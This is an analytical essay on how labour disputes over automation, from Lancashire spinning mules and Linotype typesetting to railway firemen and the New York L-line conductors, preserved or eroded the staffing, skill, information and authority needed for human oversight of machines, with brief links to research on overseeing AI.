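# When worker resistance to automation preserved or destroyed human oversight capacity

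## What it takes for a person to oversee a machine, and how that ability is lost

Human oversight of automation means watching a machine, judging whether it is going wrong, and stopping it or taking over in time. Someone has to be employed to do this, and for two centuries workers and employers have fought over how many of these jobs there should be, who may fill them, and what the holder must know and may decide. In disputes from the spinning mills of the 1820s to the union contracts on artificial intelligence (AI) of the 2020s, some workers who resisted a machine ended up keeping skilled people beside it, while others kept the jobs without the skill, or lost both. The outcome affects how well someone can take over when the machine later fails.

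The L line of the New York subway is a small case of this. On 19 June 2005 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) began running some L trains without conductors, the crew members who watch the platform and see passengers safely through the doors. That left the train operator as the only crew member, and the MTA planned to give the driving to a computer. In *Subway Automation Threatens Jobs and Safety*, published in Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, the operator Steve Downs predicted that drivers would become machine-minders who push a button every 20 seconds to prove they are awake. An arbitrator, Richard Adelman, ordered the conductors back that August. He ruled again in February 2006 that removing them would violate an agreement with Local 100 of the Transport Workers Union (Newman, 2006). Computers took over the driving in February 2009, at first outside the rush hours.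 The operators stayed aboard "in a supervisory capacity" (Vantuono, *MTA L Line trains go to full CBTC*). The conductors stayed too, because the contract protected them, according to Donohue in *L Train Goes Fully Computerized Today*.

So when the computer fails on the L, two people are on the train, but that doesn't guarantee they can take over. A forum thread, *L Subway Line To Be Run By Computers* (2009), reproduces what appears to be the transit agency's bulletin to its operators. Operators were to select automatic mode whenever it was available and conditions allowed. They were to drive by hand after an emergency stop, when taking over a train at a terminal or on a storage track, and when the device that checks their alertness gave no sound. The arbitrator had settled who would be on the train, but how much driving the operator would still practise depended on the agency's operating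 rules.

### Four conditions

Oversight capacity is the ability of the people around a machine to notice that it is going wrong, judge what to do, and stop or replace it in time. It requires someone who is present (staffing), can do the task (skill), can see what the machine is doing (information), and is allowed to overrule it (authority).

Having three of these does not make up for lacking the fourth. Suppose a computer-driven train halts in a smoky tunnel. The operator is in the cab, the display shows the fault, and the rules allow a switch to manual control. An operator who has hardly driven by hand for five years may still misjudge the braking, or lose minutes working out what to do. A fully skilled operator would be stuck just as long if the switch required permission from a control room that was not answering. Having too few staff can also make oversight fail. In April 2005 the MTA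 rehearsed an evacuation with a one-person crew and about 100 riders, a tenth of a normal load. According to Labor Notes, which took the workers' side, the drill ended early because of problems that observers thought would have killed many people in a real emergency.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed a related test for people who oversee AI systems. On their definition such a person is effective if and only if they have

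- causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control: they can choose an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

Authority covers much of causal power, and information covers much of epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the definition because a competent person, roughly, knows what to do and is able to do it, which the other requirements already cover. They accept that someone without competence is unlikely to be effective. Leaving it out is reasonable when judging whether a given person can oversee a given system today, but it hides changes in competence over decades. Negotiators can win a post in a week, but people gain and lose skill over years through the work they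 do. Staffing should also be listed separately, because the definition starts with an oversight person and so applies only where the employer has kept one.

The four conditions, in turn, leave out attention and motive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. That person could be present, skilled, informed and empowered, and still miss a failure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links attention and motive to job design, specifically stimulating tasks, autonomy and room for mastery. A collective agreement between a union and an employer can influence them only indirectly, through hours, workload and the content of the job.

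### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can erode the skills operators need when it fails. Her main examples were process plants, such as chemical works, with some from aircraft cockpits. She began with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody may have thought about supporting. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls somebody more experienced.

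An operator who takes over from a machine has to control the process by hand. An experienced operator can bring the process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. This skill in timing fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. Such a person has to wait for feedback after each action and cannot easily tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Because something is already wrong with the process when the operator takes over, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

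Operators also become worse at diagnosing problems. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. They also need a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time.

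Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated process. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can watch a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Employers also install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

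Bainbridge suggested that automated plants worked partly because former manual operators were watching them. There was "some concern", she wrote, that the systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She offered this as a worry rather than a finding. If she was right, the first years after automation are a poor guide to how safe it is to rely on human monitoring, because the people in the control room learned their trade before the plant was automated.

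She proposed automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and simulators where hands-on control is not possible. None of these is a complete remedy, since simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has anticipated. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

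Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, formally model a version of this last irony, with people and an automated checker both looking for errors. Let *m* be the probability of missing an error while the checker works, *K* the level of human skill and *G* the precision of the checker. Their key condition is ∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0, which means that more skill still reduces misses, but by less as the checker improves. An organisation that weighs costs will then buy less skill. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. Gan and Gan chose the parameters, so these figures don't measure any real workplace, but the incentive carries over. The managers in the model foresee the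 loss of skill and accept it, because practice costs money every day and failures are rare. If real managers reason like that, warning them will not be enough, and somebody else, a union or a regulator, has to want the practice kept.

Workers do not always value manual skill for the same reason. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it, because it reassures them that they could cope and gives them standing. She also saw operators whose work had shrunk to monitoring insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the job no longer justified. A union that wins such pay protects its members' income but does not help them stay able to take over from the machine.

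### Skill decay and the broken training pipeline

"Deskilling" can mean either redesigning a job so that it needs less skill or the loss of skill in people who no longer practise it. The second is called skill decay. A training pipeline is the series of junior jobs in which people learn what they will later need as senior operators or supervisors. When an employer automates those jobs, the loss differs from skill decay because the successors never learn the skills.

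Gan and Gan calculate future capacity as the current capacity that survives plus the practice and training that has newly taken effect. Decay reduces what survives, and a broken training pipeline stops the additions. If a workforce loses 10 percent of its capacity each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, retraining that starts once trouble begins adds nothing during the first three periods. By the end of them, 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, of the starting capacity is left. An organisation whose capacity must never fall below 1 therefore has to start with 1/0.729, or about 1.372.

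Skills fade with disuse, and according to the research that Gan and Gan summarise, cognitive and accuracy-based skills fade faster than physical ones. Experiments on airline pilots and studies of doctors who work with AI are consistent with this, though Gan and Gan caution that none of this evidence isolates the mechanism. Regular practice is known to counter the decay. To keep an active licence in the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who misses that minimum must work 40 hours under supervision before doing the job alone again. Such a rule keeps existing operators in practice but does not bring in new ones.

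A failing pipeline is harder to see, because output and safety may hold up until the experienced people retire. Recent papers on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction, raise both problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users may never develop the basic skills they would need to intervene, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that agents will take over the tasks on which junior staff learn judgement. In the L line's repair shops, workers still had their skills, but these no longer fitted the machine. The new cars were almost entirely electronic, and the inspector Naomi Allen told Labor Notes that the workers who maintained the old ones had no training in electronics, no training programme and no path to promotion into the new job title.

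### Braverman's thesis and Adler's reply

In Bainbridge's account nobody intends the loss of skill, but the American Marxist Harry Braverman thought that managers did. He argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that modern management separates conception from execution by moving the planning, calculation and checking of work into an office and leaving workers on the shop floor to carry out instructions "more or less blindly". He saw machinery taking this further in every industry, as control functions passed from the worker to a device that management directs, as far as possible, from outside the process. The worker overseeing the machine thus loses information and authority as well as skill.

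Braverman relied on evidence from James Bright of the Harvard Business School, who had studied thirteen highly automated production systems in the 1950s. Bright ranked mechanisation on seventeen levels, from bare hands to machines that modify their own action. The skill required of operators rose through the first four levels, fell on balance after that, and dropped steeply over the top six. Braverman pointed out that Bright wrote from management's point of view, not as an advocate for workers, which makes the finding more convincing. But the finding is about operators, and the industrialists who heard Bright's conclusions disputed them mainly over the skill that plant maintenance required.

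Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, replied that deskilling is real but local and short-term, and that skill requirements rise over the long term. From changes in the mix of occupations, he calculated that the average American job required the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling in 1900 and 11.2 in 1970. He also cited a 1967 survey of American workers, in which 170 had kept the same job for five years and seen their machines change. Of these, 53 percent said the job now needed more skill and 7 percent said it needed less. Adler noted that the survey may miss workers whose jobs were deskilled, because employers may replace them. The schooling figures rose because there were fewer farm labourers and domestic servants and more professionals, so they are weak evidence of what happened to a machinist or a weaver. Braverman had already argued that movement into new industries masks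 the decline of the old crafts.

In his reply, Adler suggested that the remaining work demands more skill because engineers automate the simpler functions first and leave people the ones that are difficult to automate. Bainbridge started from almost the same observation and reached a gloomier conclusion. The two views are compatible because automation can raise the skill a job requires, which Adler was describing, while reducing the practice it provides, which Bainbridge was describing. A workforce with more schooling than its grandparents may still contain nobody who can bring a particular plant under control by hand. Averages across an economy cannot settle whether such a person exists, so one has to look at particular jobs and at what the people in them still did from day to day.

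### Why the history is hard to read

Motives in particular disputes can be hard to separate, because workers resist machines to protect their pay, jobs, safety or bargaining power, and usually several of these at once. Local 100 campaigned on the L line in the name of safety, as did its allies. In a news story that the rail union BLET reposted, Representative Jerrold Nadler asked when anyone had last seen a computer evacuate a train. Yet nearly 3,000 jobs were also at stake, and Labor Notes quoted Downs as saying that the union's leaders had chosen not to talk about them. A few years later, according to the Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank, the union tentatively agreed to one-person trains in return for concessions that included a $2 premium for the operators. The MTA then dropped its demand for one-person trains because it hoped to save on health care, Grynbaum (2009) reported,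 but an arbitration panel found no evidence that the union had promised such savings.

A union's willingness to trade the second crew member for money does not show that safety was a pretext, since a second person is as useful in an evacuation whatever the union wanted from the negotiations. But such a union cannot be relied on to protect oversight, and neither side's stated reasons are much evidence of how the outcome affected oversight. Employers' motives are no easier to establish. Adler made this point in criticizing the historian David Noble's work on machine tools, which documented managers' wish to deskill workers without showing that it mattered more to them than technical performance.

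A harder problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the resistance, such as how L trains with a single crew member would have fared after 2005. Comparison with other cities helps a little. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) argues against a bill to require conductors on every New York subway train, an earlier version of which Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed in 2025. It reports that 94 percent of trains in major transit systems run with one operator or none. The figure makes it hard to argue that a second person is indispensable everywhere. But it doesn't measure accidents or failed evacuations, and those systems may differ from New York's in their tunnels, signals and stations. Delays can also be mistaken for the work of a union. Automatic driving came to the L years late, and Donohue attributed the delays to software problems, technical glitches and a shortage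 of suitable cars.

The surviving records are also lopsided, because strikes, crashes and arbitrations leave files, while an operator quietly correcting a machine usually does not. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it because the figures were hard to interpret. Scholars have been selective too. A review of 197 case studies from 1940 to 1985 found some that supported Braverman and some that contradicted him, and Adler observed that most of them focused on managers' intentions to deskill and did not follow how skills changed over the longer term.

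A dispute over automation can leave oversight in one of several states. The workers may keep the skill, along with enough information and authority to use it. They may keep the post but be able to do little in it; *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency. They may lose both the post and the skill. Or their resistance may hasten automation, if an employer tired of bargaining with a craft spends more on the machine that replaces it. The same agreement can also lead from one state to another over time. If it guarantees every present worker a job for life but lets the employer stop hiring apprentices, it keeps skilled people at the machine for perhaps thirty years, until the last of them retires with no trained successor.

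## Spinners and typesetters, 1825 to 1914: craft unions that kept the new machines

The cotton spinners of Lancashire and the typesetters of North America each faced a machine that automated the hardest part of their work. In both trades, members of the old craft ended up running the new machines, and their unions were still strong in 1914. An employer may keep craft workers on a new machine because their knowledge is useful, or because their union leaves the employer little choice. Keeping them helps oversight capacity only if their knowledge is needed, and historians of spinning have argued for decades about whether it was.

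### What Roberts's machine took over

The spinning mule, invented by Samuel Crompton of Bolton, could make much finer thread than the other early spinning machines, according to British Online Archives' *The Crompton Archive an Introduction*. Its spindles sat in a row on a wheeled carriage and twisted loose cotton into thread as the carriage rolled away from the rollers that fed it. The spinner then "backed off", turning the spindles briefly in reverse to free the thread coiled around their tips. Finally, the spinner wound the thread by pushing the carriage back while turning the spindles with one hand and guiding the thread with the other, to build a firm, tapered package called a cop. The thread snapped if the spindles turned too fast and went slack and tangled if they turned too slowly, and the right speed kept changing as the cop grew thicker.

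By the 1820s power drove most of the drawing out and twisting, but backing off and winding still depended on the spinner, so a spinners' strike stopped the whole mill. According to *Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles*, a long strike in 1824 gave the owners the idea of a mule that would run itself. Three of them called on Richard Roberts, a Manchester machine maker, who told them he knew nothing about cotton spinning and agreed to try only after two more visits. The Science Museum Group's *Roberts, Richard 1789* dates his patent for the self-acting mule to March 1825.

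A newspaper report from that November, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts*, describes a trial on a 120-spindle mule. Once its movements "were properly adjusted", it ran out and back nineteen times without breaking a thread. The reporter was glad that the parts were easy to adjust, since people with only moderate mechanical skill would manage them. Despite this trial, the 1825 version was a failure, and Roberts patented an improved one in 1830 after development work that cost £12,000.

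Andrew Ure, a chemist and an enthusiast for the factory system, published *The Philosophy of Manufactures* in 1835, when more than sixty mills were using the self-actor. He called the machine "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes" and concluded that once capital enlisted science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". He had some evidence from a Stockport mill, where six youths on 14 shillings a week and two young boys ran three pairs of self-actors, at a time when a man on hand mules could earn 35 or 40 shillings. Smiles also thought the machine needed only "a few boys and girls" to watch it and mend the threads.

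Ure's own book suggests that this would not work everywhere. The self-actors he saw spun coarse and medium yarn. A manufacturer of fine yarn told him that cutting the spinners' wages would save little compared with the value of their contentment, because a man who wanted to keep his pair of mules would do his utmost for the quality of the yarn. Mill owners also had reasons besides discipline to buy the machine. Grace's Guide records that in 1836 owners in Preston were considering it partly because the Factory Act had restricted child labour, and they hoped to employ adult hand-weavers as attendants instead.

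### Why the minders stayed

Ure's forecast was wrong for Lancashire. Men called minders ran the self-actors well into the twentieth century, and by the late nineteenth they had one of the best-organised and best-financed craft unions in Britain, as Lazonick points out in *Innovative Enterprise or Sweatshop Economics* (2016).

Roberts had automated the movements of the carriage and the winding, but workers still had a good deal to do. Threads kept breaking, and someone had to lean over the moving carriage and join the ends, a task called piecing. A self-actor might have more than 1,300 spindles, according to Belper North Mill's *Spinning A Revolution*. The minder also adjusted a nut on the quadrant, a swinging arm that governed how fast the spindles turned during winding, and regulated the faller, the wire that guided the thread onto the cop. Making good yarn required some knowledge of how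 different cottons behaved and how heat and damp affected the fibres.

Each minder had assistants called piecers. In Lancashire he hired, trained, supervised and paid them himself, while lists negotiated by the union set how earnings varied with output. Lazonick thinks this arrangement raised productivity and shared the gains fairly. It also meant that the minder met all four conditions of oversight: he was at the machine, had learned the work as a piecer, could see the thread, and had authority over the team. His piecers could in turn become minders, but there were about two of them to every minder and few vacancies.

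Lazonick argued in 1979 that the minders owed their survival to the strength of their union and their supervision of the piecers. This arrangement gave mill owners a cheap system of shop-floor management, and those who tried to break it up failed. Mary Freifeld replied in 1986 that Marx, relying on Ure, had misled historians. In her view, the self-actor left the spinner's quality control and "mental oversight" unchanged and only added to the work of mechanical adjustment. If she was right, the self-actor is an early exception to Braverman's thesis that machinery takes control away from the worker.

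The two positions are closer than they sound. Lazonick accepts that the remaining tasks required constant attention from experienced workers. Isaac Cohen, who compared British and American spinning, agrees with Freifeld that the work required knowledge of cotton, humidity and maintenance, but thinks a worker could learn to adjust the quadrant and the faller fairly quickly. The remaining dispute is over how long a beginner would have needed to become good enough.

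The best evidence on why the minders kept their position would be records from mills that replaced their operators. If the reason was skill, a mill that put beginners on the same mules, with the same cotton, should have made less or worse yarn for a long time. If it was union power and supervision, the beginners should have caught up within weeks, and experienced men should have lost their position wherever the union was weak.

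The evidence that historians have used is poorer. Gertjan de Groot reviews it in a chapter of de Groot and Schrover's *Women Workers and Technological Change in Europe* (1995) and complains that only trade unionists support Freifeld. His example is John Taylor, who said in 1919 that the mule "requires skilled attention". But de Groot also places Taylor in the Federation of Master Cotton Spinners, an employers' body, and employers had less reason to exaggerate their workers' skill. Taylor's testimony is therefore better evidence than de Groot allows, though it is still one man's opinion.

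Freifeld argued that Lancashire had no women minders because of a break in training, as women had once spun on short mules but that craft had died out. This explanation fits Glasgow less well. After a strike in 1837, mills there recruited many women as piecers, and they worked on every size of mule, including self-actors. By the 1840s there was no shortage of women who knew the work, according to the historian Eleanor Gordon, yet men dominated spinning there for another twenty years. So skill may explain why a mill wanted an experienced person in charge, but not which experienced people were allowed to have the job.

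### The same machine without the Lancashire union

De Groot studied a mill at Hengelo in the Netherlands that began spinning in 1867 on self-actors from Manchester. There was no textile union. The first spinners were mostly former peasants, and in that year's report the directors complained of bad workers, bad supervisors and, on average, only half the machines working. When many of the workers moved away after a fire in 1872, the mill had to train replacements from scratch. This suggests that the work required skill, but a new factory can struggle for many reasons, and the directors' complaints don't show how much of the trouble came from the spinners' inexperience.

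The mill nevertheless promoted workers in the same steps as Lancashire mills. Boys started by replacing full bobbins, became little piecers and then big piecers, and waited for a minder to retire. De Groot attributes this to imitation, arguing that Dutch owners toured English mills and came home with the idea that the self-actor was a man's machine. That may explain why the minders were men, but it is less clear that a mill with no union would have kept paying for years of experience if that experience was worthless.

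Pay gives some idea of what the union added. In 1905 a minder at Hengelo earned 11.35 guilders a week and a big piecer 8.50, a difference of about a third. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981), Lazonick's comparison of British and American spinning, gives figures for calculating the same ratio in Lancashire. In 1891 a Massachusetts mule spinner earned 32 percent more an hour than a minder in Oldham and 174 percent more than an Oldham big piecer. The minder therefore earned about 2.1 times (2.74/1.32) as much as the big piecer, and the figures for 1897 give the same result. Yet the big piecer was often a fully experienced man waiting for a vacancy, so a gap that wide is hard to explain by skill alone. It suggests that both sides of the debate are partly right, since the work called for experience and the union also raised the minder's pay.

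American mills used similar machines, but the balance of power between employers and spinners was different. In Fall River, Massachusetts, employers defeated the spinners in a series of strikes in the 1870s, and overseers on the company's payroll did much of the hiring and directing that minders did in Lancashire. Men still ran the mules and earned good wages. High American pay in general partly explains those wages, but the case is evidence against the idea that only the Lancashire system could keep an experienced spinner at the machine.

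American employers more readily replaced the mule with the ring frame, which twists and winds the thread continuously and has no carriage to run in and out. Ring frames cut labour costs at the Hengelo mill, where a full team of four on a pair of mules cost nearly 30 guilders a week in 1905, and two girls on four ring frames could make more yarn for 8. The girls' average age was 14. Rings went from 12 percent of the mill's spindles in 1905 to 55 percent in 1914, whereas in Lancashire they were still under 30 percent in 1939. De Groot attributes the delay in Lancashire to the unions there. Lazonick calculated that rings saved labour in both Britain and America, and that differences in the saving explain very little of the difference in how quickly the two countries adopted them, so relative wages, at least, do not explain it.

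The ring frame also divided up the minder's job. In Lancashire the ring spinner pieced broken threads, cleaned, and supplied the frame with fresh cotton, while a male "ring jobber" looked after the machinery. The worker who first saw a fault was therefore no longer the one who could fix it. The spinners' union had kept skilled people at the mule, but that did not help oversight of the later ring frame.

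### The Luddites and the terms of use

Neither the minders nor the printers tried for long to keep the machine out. Only some of the Luddites opposed the machines themselves, although the Museum of Science and Industry's article *Richard Arkwright* describes the Luddites as "anti-technology". The framework knitters who broke stocking frames in Nottinghamshire from 1811 were attacking a machine that their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who paid below the customary rates, made shoddy stockings from cut-up cloth, or hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and they often spared the frames of employers who kept to the rules. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, did want to stop the shearing frame, because it would replace them. The difference matters for oversight because workers can accept a machine and stay to run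 it if they are fighting over rates and training, but not if they are fighting to have it removed.

### The Linotype and the printers' claim

Until the 1880s compositors set newspapers by hand. They picked metal letters one at a time from a case, spaced each line to fit the column, and sorted the letters back into the case after printing. Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in 1886, did this work from a keyboard. Each key released a small brass mould. When the operator had assembled a line, wedges spread the words to fill the column, the machine cast the line as one bar of metal, and the moulds returned to their places. One operator could set roughly as much as three to five hand compositors, and a publisher could easily imagine employing a typist to run the machine.

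The International Typographical Union (ITU), which organised printers in the United States and Canada, decided by the end of the decade not to oppose the machine. It demanded that practical printers run the machines and that the local unions set the pay. It largely won both demands in the newspaper offices where it was strong. The union also pressed for shorter hours, which spread the remaining work among more people.

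Apprenticeship passed the skills of hand typesetting on to Linotype operators. A boy spent years setting type by hand and usually came to the keyboard only towards the end of his apprenticeship. By then he could read bad handwriting, punctuate, divide words, and judge how tightly a line would fit, all of which he needed on the Linotype. Correcting one wrong letter meant casting the whole line again, so operators who noticed a slip would often run a finger down the keys to fill up the line, intending to throw it away once it was cast. The first two columns of keys spelled "etaoin shrdlu", and the phrase appeared in newspapers when nobody caught the bad line. The override therefore depended on both the operator who saw the mistake and somebody further along who removed it.

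Compositors who moved to the Linotype keyboard were well prepared to judge whether the type was right, but hand composition had taught them nothing about cams or molten metal, so they were much less able to say why a machine had jammed. Large offices employed machinists to keep the Linotypes running, and the ITU claimed these men as well, which brought it into conflict with the machinists' union.

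George Barnett, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, studied the change in *The Introduction of the Linotype* (1904) and *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926). He thought that the printers succeeded largely because they were better operators than outsiders, and that cheaper typesetting increased printing so much that the trade absorbed most of the men the machine displaced. The ITU's membership more than doubled between 1890 and 1914. This growth, which a union in a shrinking trade could not count on, made the union's policy much easier to sustain. As with the minders, both skill and union rules favored the existing workers, so the outcome in union offices cannot show which of the two kept printers on the machines. Non-union offices are a better test because publishers there were free to try typists, and if Barnett was right, most should still have preferred printers.

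The printers' rules also kept people out. The ITU had admitted women since 1869 and insisted on equal pay for them, but few shops took girls as apprentices, so reserving the machine for fully trained printers reserved it mostly for men. Equal pay also removed an employer's main reason for hiring a woman. In spinning, those left out were the piecers who never got a pair of mules and the women in Glasgow who were trained but refused promotion. Some of them could presumably have run the machine as well as the men who did, since the route into the job that each union protected was only a rough guide to ability.

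A mill could also stop training new minders while keeping the ones it had. In the slump after 1929, the Hengelo mill replaced fifteen male piecers with young women at lower pay. The minders stayed, and they were now the only men on the team. Unless the mill was prepared to promote the women, it was no longer training anyone to succeed the minders.

The printers' approach lasted longer, but it depended on a machine that cast type in metal. When computers replaced that machine, New York's printers settled for a job guarantee in 1974.

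## Railways and newspapers, 1937 to 1985: agreements that protected jobs

Firemen on American railways bargained over jobs that were losing their main task long before New York's printers settled. A steam locomotive needed an engineer to drive it and a fireman to tend the fire and keep water in the boiler. A diesel has no fire to tend, yet the firemen's union kept members on diesels across the United States for almost fifty years after 1937. Managers called this featherbedding, meaning employing people who have no real work to do. The union replied that a train was safer with a second person keeping lookout in the cab.

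### A fireman with no fire

Most of this history comes from the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985). Presidential emergency boards are temporary panels that investigate railway disputes and recommend terms. In October 1936 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen demanded a fireman on every type of locomotive in every kind of service. It won most of this in the National Diesel Agreement of February 1937, which exempted electric commuter trains and locomotives with less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels.

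The railways later complained that six of the nine companies on their negotiating committee had owned no diesels. The large railways were then running 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, so the promise covered about one locomotive in 200 and cost them very little. Diesels entered freight service in 1941, according to *The Diesel-Electric Locomotive and the Railway Employees* (Agnew, 1952). Within about a decade they were the main source of power on American railways, and by then the firemen regarded the post as a right.

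They defended it in detail. Presidential Emergency Board No. 61's *PEB 061 Report* (1948) describes a strike ballot on the Pennsylvania Railroad involving three yard diesels that ran without firemen. Each had 88,000 pounds on its driving wheels, just under the limit. In 1950 the Brotherhood struck several railways for six days to get a second fireman on main-line diesels. It failed, but the new agreement limited the exemption for light yard engines to those already in service.

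The fireman on a diesel watched the track and called out the signals, checked the engines during the trip, and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed. He met three of the four conditions of oversight because he was present, could see what was happening and had authority to act. But on freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab too, so the railways could argue that a second person would still be keeping watch if the fireman were removed.

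### The 1963 award

The railways gave notice in November 1959 that they wanted to change many of their work rules, including the one on firemen. The dispute covered almost 200,000 employees of 195 companies, according to Presidential Emergency Board No. 154's *PEB 154 Report* (1963). Time's *An End to Featherbedding* reported the railways' claim that unnecessary work of all kinds cost them $500 million a year. Both sides agreed to put the matter to a presidential commission, which sat from late 1960 to February 1962 and held 96 days of hearings.

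The commission concluded that thousands of firemen were "not essential to the safety or efficiency of railroad operations", giving particular weight to a Canadian royal commission's finding that firemen were unnecessary on freight and yard diesels. It advised the railways to hire no more firemen for that work, to keep those with at least ten years' service, and to dismiss the rest with notice, pay and retraining. A fireman with five years' service would receive 60 percent of his past pay for 36 months.

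Negotiations failed, and in August 1963 Congress sent the dispute to a board for binding arbitration. Presidential Emergency Board No. 177's *PEB 177 Report* (1970) calls this the first law to impose arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. The arbitrators announced their award on 26 November. They found that few freight and yard jobs, if any, needed a fireman for safety. The union could choose 10 percent of those jobs in each district to keep, and the railways could phase out the others. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that both union members of the board dissented.

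The protection for individual firemen depended on how long they had served:

- Those with two years or less lost their jobs at once, with severance pay.
- Those with two to ten years kept their rights to the work, but the railways could move them to comparable jobs with five years of guaranteed earnings.
- Those with more than ten years could stay, although they had to take other engine work when the railways needed it.

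Terms were harsher for people who had worked little or not at all in recent years. About 18,000 firemen lost their jobs in the two years the award was in force, more than half of the 33,000 whom Time counted on freight and yard diesels.

### Where engineers came from

Firemen were also learning to drive. Railways generally filled engineers' jobs by promoting firemen in order of seniority, once they had passed an examination. By then a fireman had spent years beside engineers, learning where the line climbed and how a heavy train behaved under braking, and sometimes taking the controls himself. He could learn this way on a diesel as well as on a steam engine. Even if a railway didn't need him as a fireman, it might need him as an engineer ten years later.

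The railways followed the usual seniority rules and dismissed the newest firemen first, which cut off their supply of future engineers. The effect was delayed because many of the remaining firemen were ready for promotion. In 1970, after another strike, an emergency board again found no need for firemen on freight and yard diesels, but it also recommended a programme to train staff as conductors or engineers.

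The United Transportation Union (UTU), which had absorbed the firemen's union, agreed to such a programme with the railways in July 1972. United Transportation Union's *National Training Agreement* (1997), a reprint with later amendments, sets out the terms. Anyone not already qualified as an engineer had to join as a fireman and complete the training first. New firemen had to start the training within a year of being hired, and it could last no more than six months. A railway that urgently needed engineers could send firemen for training regardless of how long they had served, which suggests the negotiators expected shortages in some places.

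They also provided for on-the-job training. The trainee could drive under the engineer's direction. The engineer remained responsible for safety, but the railway could not blame him for broken couplings or rough handling while the trainee was driving. Without that protection, a cautious engineer would have had good reason to keep the controls to himself. If the trainee needed experience on a particular run, the railway could temporarily move another fireman off it, and a more senior man displaced this way lost no pay.

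So the union had kept the fireman's job long enough to turn it into an organised apprenticeship, although a much shorter one than most earlier engineers had served. A separate manning agreement signed the same day required the railways to employ enough firemen to fill passenger posts and supply trainees, but not to put one on any particular freight or yard job. This served oversight better than the 1937 rule because it tied the number of firemen to the number of engineers the railways would need.

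It lasted thirteen years. In June 1985 the UTU and most of the large railways agreed that, if further talks failed, an arbitrator would decide whether to eliminate the fireman's job. The firemen's committees rejected the deal by 46 votes to 43. Presidential Emergency Board No. 208 then recommended letting the job disappear as firemen left, and recruiting new engineers from among conductors and brakemen. The two sides adopted this plan later that year.

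The board wrote that firemen's duties had "disappeared by 1960". This was true of tending the boiler, but it does not fit well with an agreement that required every new engineer to start as a fireman. Still, the railways later trained engineers without firemen. They needed a junior job in which people could learn the railway, and the conductor's job could serve that purpose.

### The two-person crew rule

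American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is in charge of the cars, talks to dispatchers, sets hand brakes and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railways have since removed the conductor too. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* notes that the large railways had not done so by 2024 because of their labour agreements.

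The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A federal court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had also tried to block state laws on crew size. The FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) took effect that June and requires trains to carry at least two crew members unless an exception applies. Smaller railways can keep established one-person operations, or start new ones without the most hazardous cargoes, if they notify the agency and meet safety conditions. The largest railways need the agency's approval for one-person crews and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

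The FRA admitted that it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. Its main statistic was a 41 percent rise in accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. But no large railway was using one-person crews, so most of these accidents must have involved trains with at least two people aboard. The increase is a concern for railway safety, but it is little evidence that a second person prevents such accidents.

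The agency had more direct evidence of what conductors do. It cited research on how two crew members share information and catch each other's mistakes, and it collected accounts of near misses. A former engineer described a small child who stayed on the track despite the horn and bell, until the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn the child away. More than 98 percent of some 13,500 public comments supported the proposal. The comments show that a second person sometimes saves lives, but not how often.

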